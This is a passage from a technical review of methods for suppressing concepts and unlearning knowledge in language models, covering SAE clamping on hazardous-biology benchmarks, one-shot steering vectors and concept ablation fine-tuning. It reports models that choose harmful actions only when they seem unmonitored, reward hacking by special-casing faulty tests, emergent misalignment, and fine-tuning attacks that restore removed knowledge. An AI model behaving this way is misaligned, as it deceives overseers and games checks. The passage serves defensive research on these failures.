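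Nobody checked whether steering also suppressed related nouns. The judge's definition of a baby covers children up to the age of one who cannot yet walk or talk, so a text about a toddler should not count, and the test would not show whether toddlers had been suppressed too. The training data may make such spillover more likely. If the "remaining concepts" were the other six nouns, the gates learned to distinguish babies from things like clouds and balloons, with few examples of how babies differ from toddlers.

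The definitions also make the target broader or narrower than the word suggests. "Football" includes any game in which two teams try to get a round or oval ball into each other's goal. "Church" means a group of Christians with shared beliefs, not a building, so a developer who wanted to suppress descriptions of church buildings could not rely on this score.

The noun test did not include adversarial prompts written to avoid triggering the gates. Conditional steering is vulnerable to such prompts because it does nothing when its detector misses the concept. A user who described a baby in unusual terms might not trigger the gate, while constant subtraction would still push the model away from the subject.

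## Clamping SAE features to remove biology knowledge

The noun experiments measured whether a model mentioned a concept. Unlearning has the harder aim of removing specific knowledge from a trained model so that it can no longer answer questions about a subject. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats removing knowledge as a different problem from removing toxic language, because models represent the two differently.

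Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove biology knowledge using SAE features. They used WMDP-bio, a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Google's gemma-2b-it, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, answered 44.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the four options.

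Even this filter doesn't guarantee that the model's correct answers come from knowledge of biology. When the researchers removed the question and showed only the options, the model still chose the right one in every order for 39 of the 172 questions.

### How clamping changes an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads an activation h and gives each feature a strength, f, which is zero for most features at any one token. The decoder holds a vector, v, for each feature and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

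h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + e

Here b is a constant vector and e is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. The SAE that Farrell and colleagues trained for gemma-2b-it had about 16,000 features, of which about 20 were active at a typical token.

Clamping fixes a feature's strength at a chosen value, t. Farrell and colleagues clamp a feature only at tokens where it is already active:

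h ← h + (t − f)v, if f > 0

Setting t = 0 deletes the feature's contribution, and a negative t also adds the feature's vector in reverse. The formula keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found that dropping this error, by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, harmed performance on text they wanted to preserve, even before they removed any feature.

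### One feature at layer 9

The main example uses feature 9163 at layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it. The feature activates on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 in 176,000 tokens of WMDP-bio, but only 2.6 in the same amount of ordinary web text.

Farrell and colleagues clamped it while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in animals, to which the correct answer was A.

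| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| Down to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A begins to fall and C, a wrong answer, begins to rise |
| −18 to −20 | C reaches a probability above 0.99 |
| Beyond −20, down to −200 | The probabilities stay about the same |

Setting the feature to zero therefore had no noticeable effect, and the answer changed only at values well below zero. The model's loss on web text barely rose until after the answer had changed. At more negative values, the loss rose by several orders of magnitude but remained small in absolute terms.

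Clamping the feature to values as low as −30 didn't reduce accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects, so between roughly −20 and −30 the answer changes without measurable damage elsewhere. But the check used only 97 questions, on US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. It couldn't show whether the model still understood harmless biology, much of which involves natural selection and mutation, the concepts this feature represents.

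As a control, Farrell and colleagues clamped other features chosen at random from those active on the same question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but had large side effects. Only biology features changed the answer with small side effects. The researchers report that single features worked on a subset of the WMDP-bio questions, but they don't count how many questions any one feature affected.

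### Why zero and −20 differ so much

Suppose two features are active at a token: v₁ = (1, 0) with strength 2, and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with strength 3. If b and e are zero, the activation is (3.8, 2.4). Clamping the first feature to zero gives (1.8, 2.4). The projection onto v₁ is still 1.8, because the second feature points partly in the same direction. Removing that projection would have left (0, 2.4), so clamping to zero is the weaker edit in this case. Clamping the first feature to −20 gives (−18.2, 2.4), because the second feature's contribution of 1.8 along v₁ is too small to offset the −20.

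An SAE may split a subject like evolution across many overlapping features and leave some of it in the error term. After one feature is deleted, later layers can still use the other features, the error term, and whatever the model has stored at tokens where the deleted feature was never active.

Clamping to −20 also changes an activation more than clamping to zero does. Clamping to zero moves it by no more than the feature's strength, which for feature 9163 was at most about 11, while clamping to −20 moves it by 20 plus that strength. Clamping to −20 also overshoots, as subtraction can, by giving the feature a negative strength, which never occurs in ordinary text.

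### Wrong answers and missing knowledge

After clamping, the model gave C as high a probability as it had given A before. If clamping had only deleted a fact, the four probabilities should have moved towards 25 per cent each. Feature 9163 was active mainly on the words of the correct option, A, so clamping it changed that option more than the others. The edit may therefore have made the model treat the text of A as wrong without removing any knowledge.

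Reordering the options gives mixed evidence. With the clamp, the model answered wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders and correctly in 5. That is about chance, since a model that guesses or always picks the same letter gets 6 right on average. For other features and questions, the clamp changed the answer in anywhere from 2 to 24 orders. Random guessing would give wrong answers in all 24 orders only about once in a thousand attempts, so where that happened, the clamp had probably made the model consistently favour a wrong option.

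Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the edit mattered, by using the biology features to decide when to intervene but clamping randomly chosen features instead. On gemma-2-2b-it, a newer model of similar size, this removed much less biology knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text, so the effect depended partly on the biology directions. On gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well. In that model, the SAE may mainly be detecting biology questions, with any large enough change to the activations then disrupting the answer.

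In both models the weights stay the same. As Farrell and colleagues acknowledge, the knowledge is still there, and only the output changes.

### Clamping several features together

To affect more questions, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it. They discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text, then chose the remaining features that were most often active on texts related to biological weapons.

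Clamping 10 or 20 features removed a large share of the correct answers. The researchers compared the results with those of a fine-tuning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU changes the weights of a few layers so that text from a "forget" set produces activations pointing in a random direction. A second term in its training objective keeps activations on a "retain" set close to the original model's.

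At similar levels of WMDP-bio accuracy, clamping hurt performance on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on web text less. Web text is a weak test because biology features are rarely active in it. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve a great deal to compete with fine-tuning. RMU also showed signs of disrupting the model, as gemma-2b-it chose option A for 62 per cent of the questions after RMU, up from 25 per cent before.

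Part of the trouble may lie in the SAE training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction of activations and so favours patterns that vary a lot over small, specific ones. Zehavi and colleagues measured the difference in size between background and target patterns in a Qwen model fine-tuned on facts about fictional authors. The three strongest directions in background text carried about 329 times as much energy (average squared size) as the three strongest directions left in the text to be forgotten after they removed the background directions. A feature from an SAE trained this way is therefore likely to mix the target with a good deal else.

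Their remedy is to also train the SAE on paraphrases of the same facts, with an objective that rewards features that the paraphrases share and other text lacks. They report much better results than with ordinary SAE features, competitive with RMU. They tested it only on the fictional authors, a much narrower target than biology.

### Conditional clamping against RMU

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by choosing features more strictly and clamping less often. They worked at layer 7 of gemma-2-2b, the base version of the newer model, and developed two methods:

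- Clamp Prime clamps the selected biology features to −300. The method is supposed to wait until a feature's strength is slightly above zero, but the published settings for the best version list the ordinary clamp, with a threshold of exactly zero.
- Refusal Clamp uses ten selected features only as triggers. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different feature, which an automatic labeller associated with refusal, to −500.

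Refusal Clamp is an odd design, because a negative value should make the model less likely to refuse. Its low score on WMDP-bio may be due more to the strength of the intervention than to what the feature represents.

The table gives accuracy on all 1,273 WMDP-bio questions and on 725 MMLU questions. The combined score is the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy the model kept, multiplied by the share of above-chance WMDP-bio accuracy it lost.

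| Method | WMDP-bio | MMLU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the best combined score, but by only 0.016, and it is almost 5 percentage points behind RMU on MMLU, so a developer who cared most about general ability would choose RMU. The figures are each method's best result on this score, which means the test questions helped to choose the settings. Khoriaty and colleagues also chose the SAE features by comparing dangerous biology with safe biology, but trained RMU with Wikipedia text as its retain set. They note that this may have taught RMU to treat biology in general as dangerous.

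They also ran an adversarial test, using an automatic search for a string of characters that would make the model give the correct answer when added to a WMDP-bio question. The search failed against both RMU and Refusal Clamp, and both models produced gibberish. The test used a single question and a limited search, so it is weak evidence about stronger attacks. The gibberish suggests that a model can score low on multiple-choice questions because it has lost the ability to write about the subject at all.

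### New questions in the same subject

Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG) uses the whole input to determine whether to clamp features. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, first select features that are much stronger on hazardous biology papers than on Wikipedia text. For each new input, DSG calculates the share of tokens where at least one of these features is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, DSG clamps all the selected features to a negative value at every token. Otherwise, it changes nothing. The researchers set the threshold so that only about 5 per cent of the Wikipedia passages would exceed it.

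A single mention of a virus in a history question is therefore unlikely to trigger the clamp, unlike with the token-level gating described earlier. When a question does trigger it, DSG also edits the tokens where the features are inactive.

On gemma-2-2b-it, the researchers tested 522 WMDP-bio questions that the model had answered correctly in every order of the answer options. After DSG it still answered 29.6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50.0 per cent after RMU and 59.2 per cent after the 2024 clamping method. With each method, the model kept at least 99 per cent of its correct answers on 305 MMLU questions. Ablations support the whole-input rule, because strongly clamping the same features without it also removed the biology answers but lowered MMLU accuracy.

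None of the methods used the test questions for training, so the results show generalisation from research papers to held-out questions in the same subject. However, as in the noun test, Muhamed and colleagues reported each method's lowest score among settings that stayed within a limit on capability loss, which slightly overstates every method's performance. The 99 per cent rule may also have excluded RMU's stronger settings.

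The MMLU subjects are again mostly far from biology. A harmless question about the immune system might well exceed the threshold, and this test wouldn't show it.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model to weaken selected SAE features on virology abstracts while keeping its activations on general biology close to the original ones. This changes the weights, so the finished model needs no SAE. The evaluation also covered harmless biology and split the questions more strictly, using half to choose among 200 settings for each method and the other half for the results below. Fluency is AxBench's score out of 2, here for text on biology topics.

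| Model and method | WMDP-bio | School and college biology | All of MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no change | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no change | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

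RMU and CRISP both brought WMDP-bio accuracy fairly close to chance. RMU also lowered accuracy on ordinary biology by 9.1 percentage points on Llama and 6.5 on Gemma, while CRISP lowered it by only 2.7 and 0.8. This is the best evidence among these studies that a method based on SAE features can remove one part of a subject and keep a closely related part.

Muhamed and colleagues tried choosing features for DSG only by searching their labels for "Biology", and DSG still outperformed RMU after they tuned the threshold. But such a search could miss relevant features. One that CRISP chose in Gemma had a label about flowers but was also active on text about viral replication.

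### New formats and open-ended text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with four options. A model could fail these and still explain the same material well in a paragraph, or the reverse.

The two formats can give different results, as CRISP's fluency scores show. On Llama, CRISP lowered accuracy on school and college biology by less than 4 per cent of its original value but lowered fluency by 38 per cent. In the published samples, RMU's version of Llama answered a harmless prompt about viral replication with a string of disconnected small words, while CRISP's version continued with a plausible explanation.

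These prompts measured whether the model could still write about harmless biology. Ashuach and colleagues tested the removal of hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, not by asking the model to write it out. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), a later study of unlearning on WMDP, also used only multiple-choice questions and leaves open-ended formats for further validation.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested DSG in other formats, though not on biology. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on news articles or the Harry Potter books, then used DSG to try to remove what it had learned. They tested whether the model could still answer questions about the content and whether it could reproduce passages word for word. On the news articles, DSG lowered the question score by 98.5 per cent but the word-for-word score by only 44.2 per cent. On the books, the reductions were 94.7 and 44.7 per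 cent. Any fluent continuation can be expected to overlap somewhat with the original wording, so the word-for-word score shouldn't fall to zero. Even so, the drop in the question score was a poor guide to how well DSG blocked the text itself.

### Recovering the removed knowledge

Anyone who can run the model without the clamp gets the knowledge back immediately. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore consider clamping suitable only for models whose weights stay private. Even when the weights are private, some customers can fine-tune a model through a company's interface.

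Muhamed and colleagues simulated such a customer by fine-tuning gemma-2-2b-it on the WMDP-bio test questions for ten passes. The model treated with RMU recovered quickly and eventually scored higher than an untreated model given the same fine-tuning. Accuracy rose slowly when DSG was applied only after fine-tuning. When DSG was active during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed at chance for about six passes and then recovered, but the model's MMLU score fell somewhat. Combining RMU with DSG at test time gave the best protection, keeping accuracy near 25 per cent throughout.

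Because the attack trained on the same questions that measured recovery, a rising score may partly reflect newly memorised answers. A harder test would fine-tune the model on some of the removed material and test it on the rest. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to this by fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten data, then measuring how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. Answers became easier to extract from models treated with RMU in the usual way, and a different rule for updating the weights reduced this increase.

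Other studies from 2026 found similar results for RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) lowered accuracy after relearning on WMDP-bio by adding a term to RMU's objective. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) added a training stage after RMU on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which reduced recovery from both harmful retraining and harmless instruction tuning. Recovery may not require training, since *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that existing unlearning methods fail when a developer compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to make it cheaper to run.

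CRISP changes the model's weights too, so removing a clamp can't undo it. But Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether the model could relearn the knowledge, and they describe resistance to adversarial extraction as an open question.

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use SAE features only to detect when the model is entering a forbidden subject, and then replace the answer with "I don't know" rather than trying to remove the knowledge. They tested the method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions instead of biology, and report that forgetting changed by less than 1 per cent under three attacks on the weights or the decoding. They prove that if the replacement reveals nothing, the knowledge can leak only where the detector misses the subject.

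## Suppression trained on one or a few examples

The biology experiments used collections of research papers, and the preference-trained vectors needed 72 pairs of answers per concept. But a developer who discovers a rare failure may have only one example of it. In 2025, Dunefsky and Cohan trained each steering vector on a single example and tested whether it worked on other prompts.

### Promotion, suppression and mixed training

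Training requires a prompt and a target text. As with RePS, it changes only the vector. The formulas below follow *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026). In them, pₖ is the probability that the steered model gives to the target's k-th token, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens.

- Promotion raises the probability of the target: L₊ = −Σ log pₖ
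- Suppression lowers it: L₋ = −Σ log(1 − pₖ)
- Mixed training raises one text and lowers another: L₊(wanted text) + L₋(unwanted text)

Promotion applies the language-modelling objective from earlier to one example. To suppress a behaviour, a developer has to subtract a promotion vector, whereas adding a vector trained with the suppression loss works against the unwanted text.

The suppression loss penalises each token's probability separately. Suppose an unwanted text has three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The chance of the whole text is 16 per cent, and the loss is 4.83. If the vector lowers only the first probability, to 0.01, the chance of the whole text falls to under 1 per cent, but the loss only falls to 4.62 because the second and third tokens are still likely once the first has appeared. Training therefore also favours a vector that can stop the unwanted text after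 it has begun.

Suppression has the strongest training effect on text that the model is already likely to write. The gradient of its loss with respect to a token's logit is pₖ, so a token with a probability of 0.001 provides almost no signal. For promotion, the size of the gradient is 1 − pₖ, which is largest for unlikely tokens. A real example of a failure suits suppression well, because the model has already written such text. But the loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, which is the reason to add a promoted text.

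Pushing either loss towards zero on a few examples can make the output incoherent. Meek and colleagues avoid this by training on an example only while its loss exceeds a set target. They study reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by writing special cases to pass a faulty test. Their larger training set has 108 sentences in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model commits to a hack, each paired with six short honest alternatives.

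Meek and colleagues train one version of the vector through a cap, which removes only the part of the projection above a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is one-sided removal. The program uses the same cap when the model runs, so this vector does not have to transfer from one kind of edit to another, as the RePS vectors did. They report that steering with several kinds of vector substantially reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of capability, and that vectors built from coding tasks also worked in other domains.

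### One benign prompt in the Poser test

Dunefsky and Cohan tested their vectors on a model that had learned to misbehave only when a scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it closely. It is one of 36 models that Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B for *Poser*. Each model reads a role-play scenario and gives a letter to choose between a benign and a harmful action. In one scenario, an AI system that controls smart-home devices can sell the customers' data. Half of the models misbehave in this way when they seem to be unmonitored, and the other half always choose the benign action.

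Poser's rules allow a developer to use only prompts on which both kinds of model behave well, because in practice a developer may not know which prompts trigger the bad behaviour. Clymer and colleagues used such prompts to compute a difference-of-means vector for whether it was safe to misbehave. Adding the vector made the misbehaving models choose more harmful actions, but so did subtracting it or adding random noise. The researchers concluded that the direction was probably not meaningful.

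Dunefsky and Cohan kept to the same restriction. They trained each vector at layer 10 on one prompt where the model chose the benign action, so that adding the vector would make it choose the harmful one. They then tested both signs on separate scenarios. These are the results for the best vector:

| Edit | The model's choice without steering | Answers that changed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
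| Adding the vector | Benign | 93.4% | Yes |
| Subtracting the vector | Harmful | 83.4% | Yes |
| Subtracting the vector | Benign | 1.10% | No |
| Adding the vector | Harmful | 15.9% | No |

The second and third rows matter most for suppression. Subtracting the vector corrected about five in six harmful choices and changed about one in ninety benign ones. The low rate of unwanted changes is important because there are only two possible answers, so an edit that made the model choose at random would change about half of the answers in every row. At later layers, Dunefsky and Cohan found a vector that reversed the model's answer on every prompt. Such a vector would be useless even though it would score 100 per cent in the two rows for intended changes.

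This is a harder test of generalisation than most tests on held-out prompts, because the vector was trained on a scenario with good oversight but worked on scenarios with poor oversight when applied with the opposite sign.

The result covers only one of the 18 misbehaving models, and the test scenarios share the format of the training scenario. Clymer and colleagues had trained the behaviour into the model with about 1,200 examples of a simple rule, which may have given the behaviour an unusually clean direction. The test also cannot show whether promotion or suppression is the better objective, because promoting B and suppressing A have the same loss if the model puts all its probability on the letters A and B.

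### How much depends on the example

The 83.4 per cent figure is for the best vector. Dunefsky and Cohan chose that vector by its results on the test scenarios, so it would probably score lower on new ones. They found that effectiveness varied with the training prompt, although among vectors of length 15, the largest tested, the median vector also performed well.

*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) gives a clearer idea of how wide the spread can be. It used the same losses to stop a model that describes images from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. Without steering, 53.0 per cent of the model's captions contained such an object. Training a separate vector for every image lowered the rate to 47.8 per cent. A vector trained on one randomly selected image and applied to 500 others gave a rate of 51.4 per cent, plus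 or minus 3.11.

On average, the reusable vector achieved less than a third of the reduction. If 3.11 is the standard deviation across training images and the results are roughly normally distributed, about three in ten vectors would make the model perform worse than it does without steering.

Shi and colleagues therefore choose the training image instead of drawing it at random. They sample several answers to each candidate question and pick the question with the most varied scores, because the model is neither reliably right nor reliably wrong on it. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest the simpler precaution of testing each vector on one or two validation examples before using it. Both approaches need slightly more data than the single example used to train the vector.

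Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors on different examples of the same behaviour, and the vectors pointed in very different directions. Training on one example apparently finds one of many directions that work. Two vectors could therefore perform equally well on a test but have different side effects elsewhere.

A follow-up post, *one shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment too*, shows that such side effects can extend well beyond the trained task. Dunefsky trained vectors to make a Qwen coding model write one piece of malicious code, then added them while the model answered unrelated questions. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, the model sometimes wrote "Resistance is futile". With one of the vectors, weak steering mostly produced general hostility, while strong steering produced more talk of computer security. The experiment tested only promotion, not suppression. If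 subtracting a vector works similarly, steering strength could determine how broad a behaviour it suppresses.

### Five examples per concept in Policy Projector

Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Maps*, tried suppression with one to five examples. They built Policy Projector, a tool that lets safety specialists write rules such as "if a message contains graphic violence, leave the graphic details out of the summary". Twelve specialists at Apple tried it on a model that summarises emails and text messages. They wrote rules to suppress five concepts: graphic violence, discrimination, name calling, serious family troubles and one-sided statements about disputed territories.

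The researchers collected ten examples of each concept and split them into training and test sets. One of them wrote a summary of each training example that left out the concept. They then used a method called ReFT to train a small intervention on the activations of Llama 3 8B to imitate these summaries. ReFT doesn't subtract a concept vector, so the result provides little evidence about negated vectors in particular.

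An LLM judge found the concept in 72 per cent of the original model's summaries of test messages. After training on five examples, the rate fell to 31 per cent. Three examples gave similar results, and training took about 24 seconds per concept.

The test is small, with 500 summaries from four versions of the model, each tested five times on what works out at 25 messages. The standard deviation of 0.40 around the average of 0.31 is close to the largest possible, which suggests that the intervention nearly always worked on some messages and nearly always failed on others. Some of the 31 per cent of summaries still flagged may be false alarms. In a separate check, a classifier based on the same judge model found almost every case of a concept, but about a third of the cases it flagged did not contain it.

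The test used held-out prompts for the trained concepts and didn't include adversarial prompts or related concepts. It also didn't score the summaries for accuracy. In one published sample, the original model wrote that the sender was insulting a group of people. After training on one example, the model wrote "You guys are losers", which repeats the insult instead of describing it. The version trained on five examples wrote that someone was being mean to the group and calling them names. This summary is milder but still includes the name-calling, as an accurate summary must.

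### Removing a phrase and keeping the behaviour

Dunefsky and Cohan ran an experiment on Gemma-2-2B-it that separates the wording of a behaviour from the behaviour itself. If a user asks what Albert Einstein is best known for, and the developer starts the model's answer with the false statement that he is best known as a musician, the model usually writes "Just kidding!" or a similar phrase, then explains that he was a physicist.

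The researchers tried to stop these retractions with one-example vectors and, for comparison, with contrastive activation addition. Both kinds of steering removed phrases like "Just kidding!" from all the answers. But the model still switched to true information, now without warning, instead of going on to describe Einstein's musical career.

Suppression would look complete in a search for the phrases, but the model still abandoned the false statement. The result is arguably worse for a reader than before, because the answer now contains an unacknowledged contradiction.

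The suppression loss for a stock phrase can fall close to zero while most answers still return to the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model retracts a false statement with a stock phrase in 90 per cent of its answers, switches to the truth without one in 8 per cent, and continues the falsehood in 2 per cent. If steering eliminates the stock phrases and keeps the ratio between the other two outcomes the same, the model switches to the truth without a stock phrase in 80 per cent of its answers and continues the falsehood in 20 per cent.

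Dunefsky and Cohan first suspected that training had failed to find the right direction, so they measured how unlikely answers were under the base version of Gemma, after showing it ordinary answers about real facts. Answers that stayed false throughout were by far the least likely, while those that switched abruptly from false to true were much closer in likelihood to ordinary answers. Some steered answers, from promotion vectors at layers 11 and 13, were more likely than these abrupt switches.

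They conclude that the base model can already recover from a false statement. If so, suppressing the stock phrases removes only one way of expressing that ability. However, the measure is biased, because a base model that has just read a series of true statements will treat any false one as unlikely. A low score therefore reflects accuracy as well as natural writing, and it can't show that steering has removed the tendency to return to the truth.

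### Forbidden words and the white bear

A model can also avoid a word and still write about the subject when the restriction comes from a prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, investigated this by adding instructions such as "Do not mention white bear" to a request to describe an arctic environment. The title refers to a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. Because the study tests prompting rather than steering, it is a comparison for the Gemma result, not further evidence about vectors.

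The experiments covered 17 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of answers that named the concept and the average semantic similarity between answer and concept.

| Instruction | Answers naming the concept | Semantic similarity | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Include the concept | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Do not mention the concept | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
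| Do not mention an unrelated concept | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

Across matched pairs, the ban raised similarity to the concept by 0.012 compared with no instruction (d = 0.23). This is a small effect, about a tenth of the rise from asking for the concept. If the differences are roughly normal, the answer with the ban was closer to the concept in about 59 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

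Banning an unrelated concept raised similarity more than banning the concept itself, so naming the forbidden concept may contribute little to the rise. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because some answers in the other conditions name the concept, which raises their similarity.

The zero also needs caution because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that named the banned concept from their analysis of the bans. If this exclusion accounts for all 33 missing answers, the model broke the ban about 8 per cent of the time, not far below the 10 per cent expected with no instruction.

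Similarity is also an imperfect sign of failure. When told not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. A developer might want that, or might want the model to avoid the whole subject. The similarity score can't be used to tell a useful related answer from a leak.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect on word probabilities. In most of the nine models tested, a forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. The paper's main measure compares these two positions, so it may partly reflect how recently the word appeared in the prompt. A steering vector removes this source of rebound because it doesn't add the word to the prompt, but a behaviour can survive even without that source, as it did in the Gemma model.

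## Removing a trait while the model is being fine-tuned

Most of the interventions so far act on a finished model, and the developer has to keep applying them whenever the model runs. When an unwanted trait comes from fine-tuning, the developer can instead intervene during fine-tuning and then run the resulting model normally. Two methods from 2025 do this in apparently opposite ways. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training, while preventative steering adds it.

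### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The main test case is an effect that Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, point out that the training examples came from a model instructed to hide the flaws, as a malicious actor would. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as educational material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

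A model can therefore fit the original data in two ways. It can learn the narrow habit of writing flawed code, or it can become the type of assistant that would deceive its users, which also produces flawed code. Both lower the training loss, and nothing in the data favours the narrow habit.

Not every model becomes broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly at the largest sizes.

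### How CAFT blocks one of the solutions

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, find directions linked to the unwanted solution, apply projection removal along them throughout fine-tuning, and then run the model without any intervention. They tried two ways of finding the directions.

- Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a model that has already had ordinary fine-tuning. It compares that model's activations with the original model's and finds the directions along which the differences vary most. The researchers read the texts with the highest and lowest projections onto each direction to see what it represents.
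- The other method uses SAE features. The researchers rank them in several ways, then read the texts on which the top features are most active.

Some of the directions the researchers chose responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. The researchers used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, so they didn't need the test questions or examples of harmful answers to them. Somebody still had to look at each direction and decide whether it was unwanted.

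During training, projection removal affects the gradients as well as the activations. Take the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) from the worked example at the start, and suppose the gradient of the loss at the edited activation is (1, 0). Backpropagating through the edit removes the gradient's projection onto w, so the earlier layers receive (0.64, −0.48). They can still learn to change the activation in other ways, but increasing its projection onto w no longer affects the loss. The later layers receive an activation whose projection onto w is zero on every example, so they can't learn to use it either. Training should instead find a solution that lowers the loss without depending on w.

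The model may not learn the solution the developer wanted. kh4dien and colleagues warn that it may work around an incomplete set of directions, or learn another unwanted behaviour that nobody anticipated.

### Results on insecure code

With directions from PCA, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters and by a factor of 6 in a Mistral model with 24 billion. SAE features reduced them less. Both models could still write insecure code, the task they were fine-tuned on.

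CAFT could in principle reduce misalignment just by making the model learn less. To check, kh4dien and colleagues trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than models that were equally good at writing insecure code. Directions the researchers chose by reading the texts also worked better than random directions or the highest-ranked ones.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list CAFT results beside those of ordinary fine-tuning for a coding model of the same size:

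| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure completions on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of insecure completions by 54 percentage points. CAFT with PCA, which was more effective at removing the trait, kept 83 per cent of that gain, and CAFT with SAE features kept 88 per cent.

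The comparison is rough. The CAFT rows cite the earlier work, and a fall from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent is eightfold, not 18-fold, so the figures for ordinary fine-tuning probably come from a separate run. The misalignment rates also exclude incoherent answers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues included them, the rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1 per cent, but they don't give an equivalent figure for CAFT. They also asked eight questions 100 times each, which is much less informative than asking 800 different questions.

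In one respect this is a harder test of generalisation than most of those described so far, because fine-tuning used only code and the intervention changed the answers to questions on unrelated subjects. But the questions were not adversarial. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which three common mitigations made misalignment less frequent but also made it conditional on triggers in the prompt, some of them entirely benign. A test with ordinary questions would miss this kind of misalignment.

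### A misleading cue in every training example

In each of two further tasks, every training example contained the same misleading cue. One task asks the model to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training always matches the gender associated with the profession mentioned. The other presents two questions with two sets of answers, and the model has to learn to ignore one of the questions. Because the cue and the intended rule lead to the same answer in every training example, more training on the same data can't correct the model.

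The test examples reverse the cue, so a model that relies on it entirely would score zero, worse than guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most versions of the two-question task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0 to near 100 per cent in some cases, and SAE features worked better than PCA here. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025), reports that the method eliminated the gender cue and succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of the two-question task.

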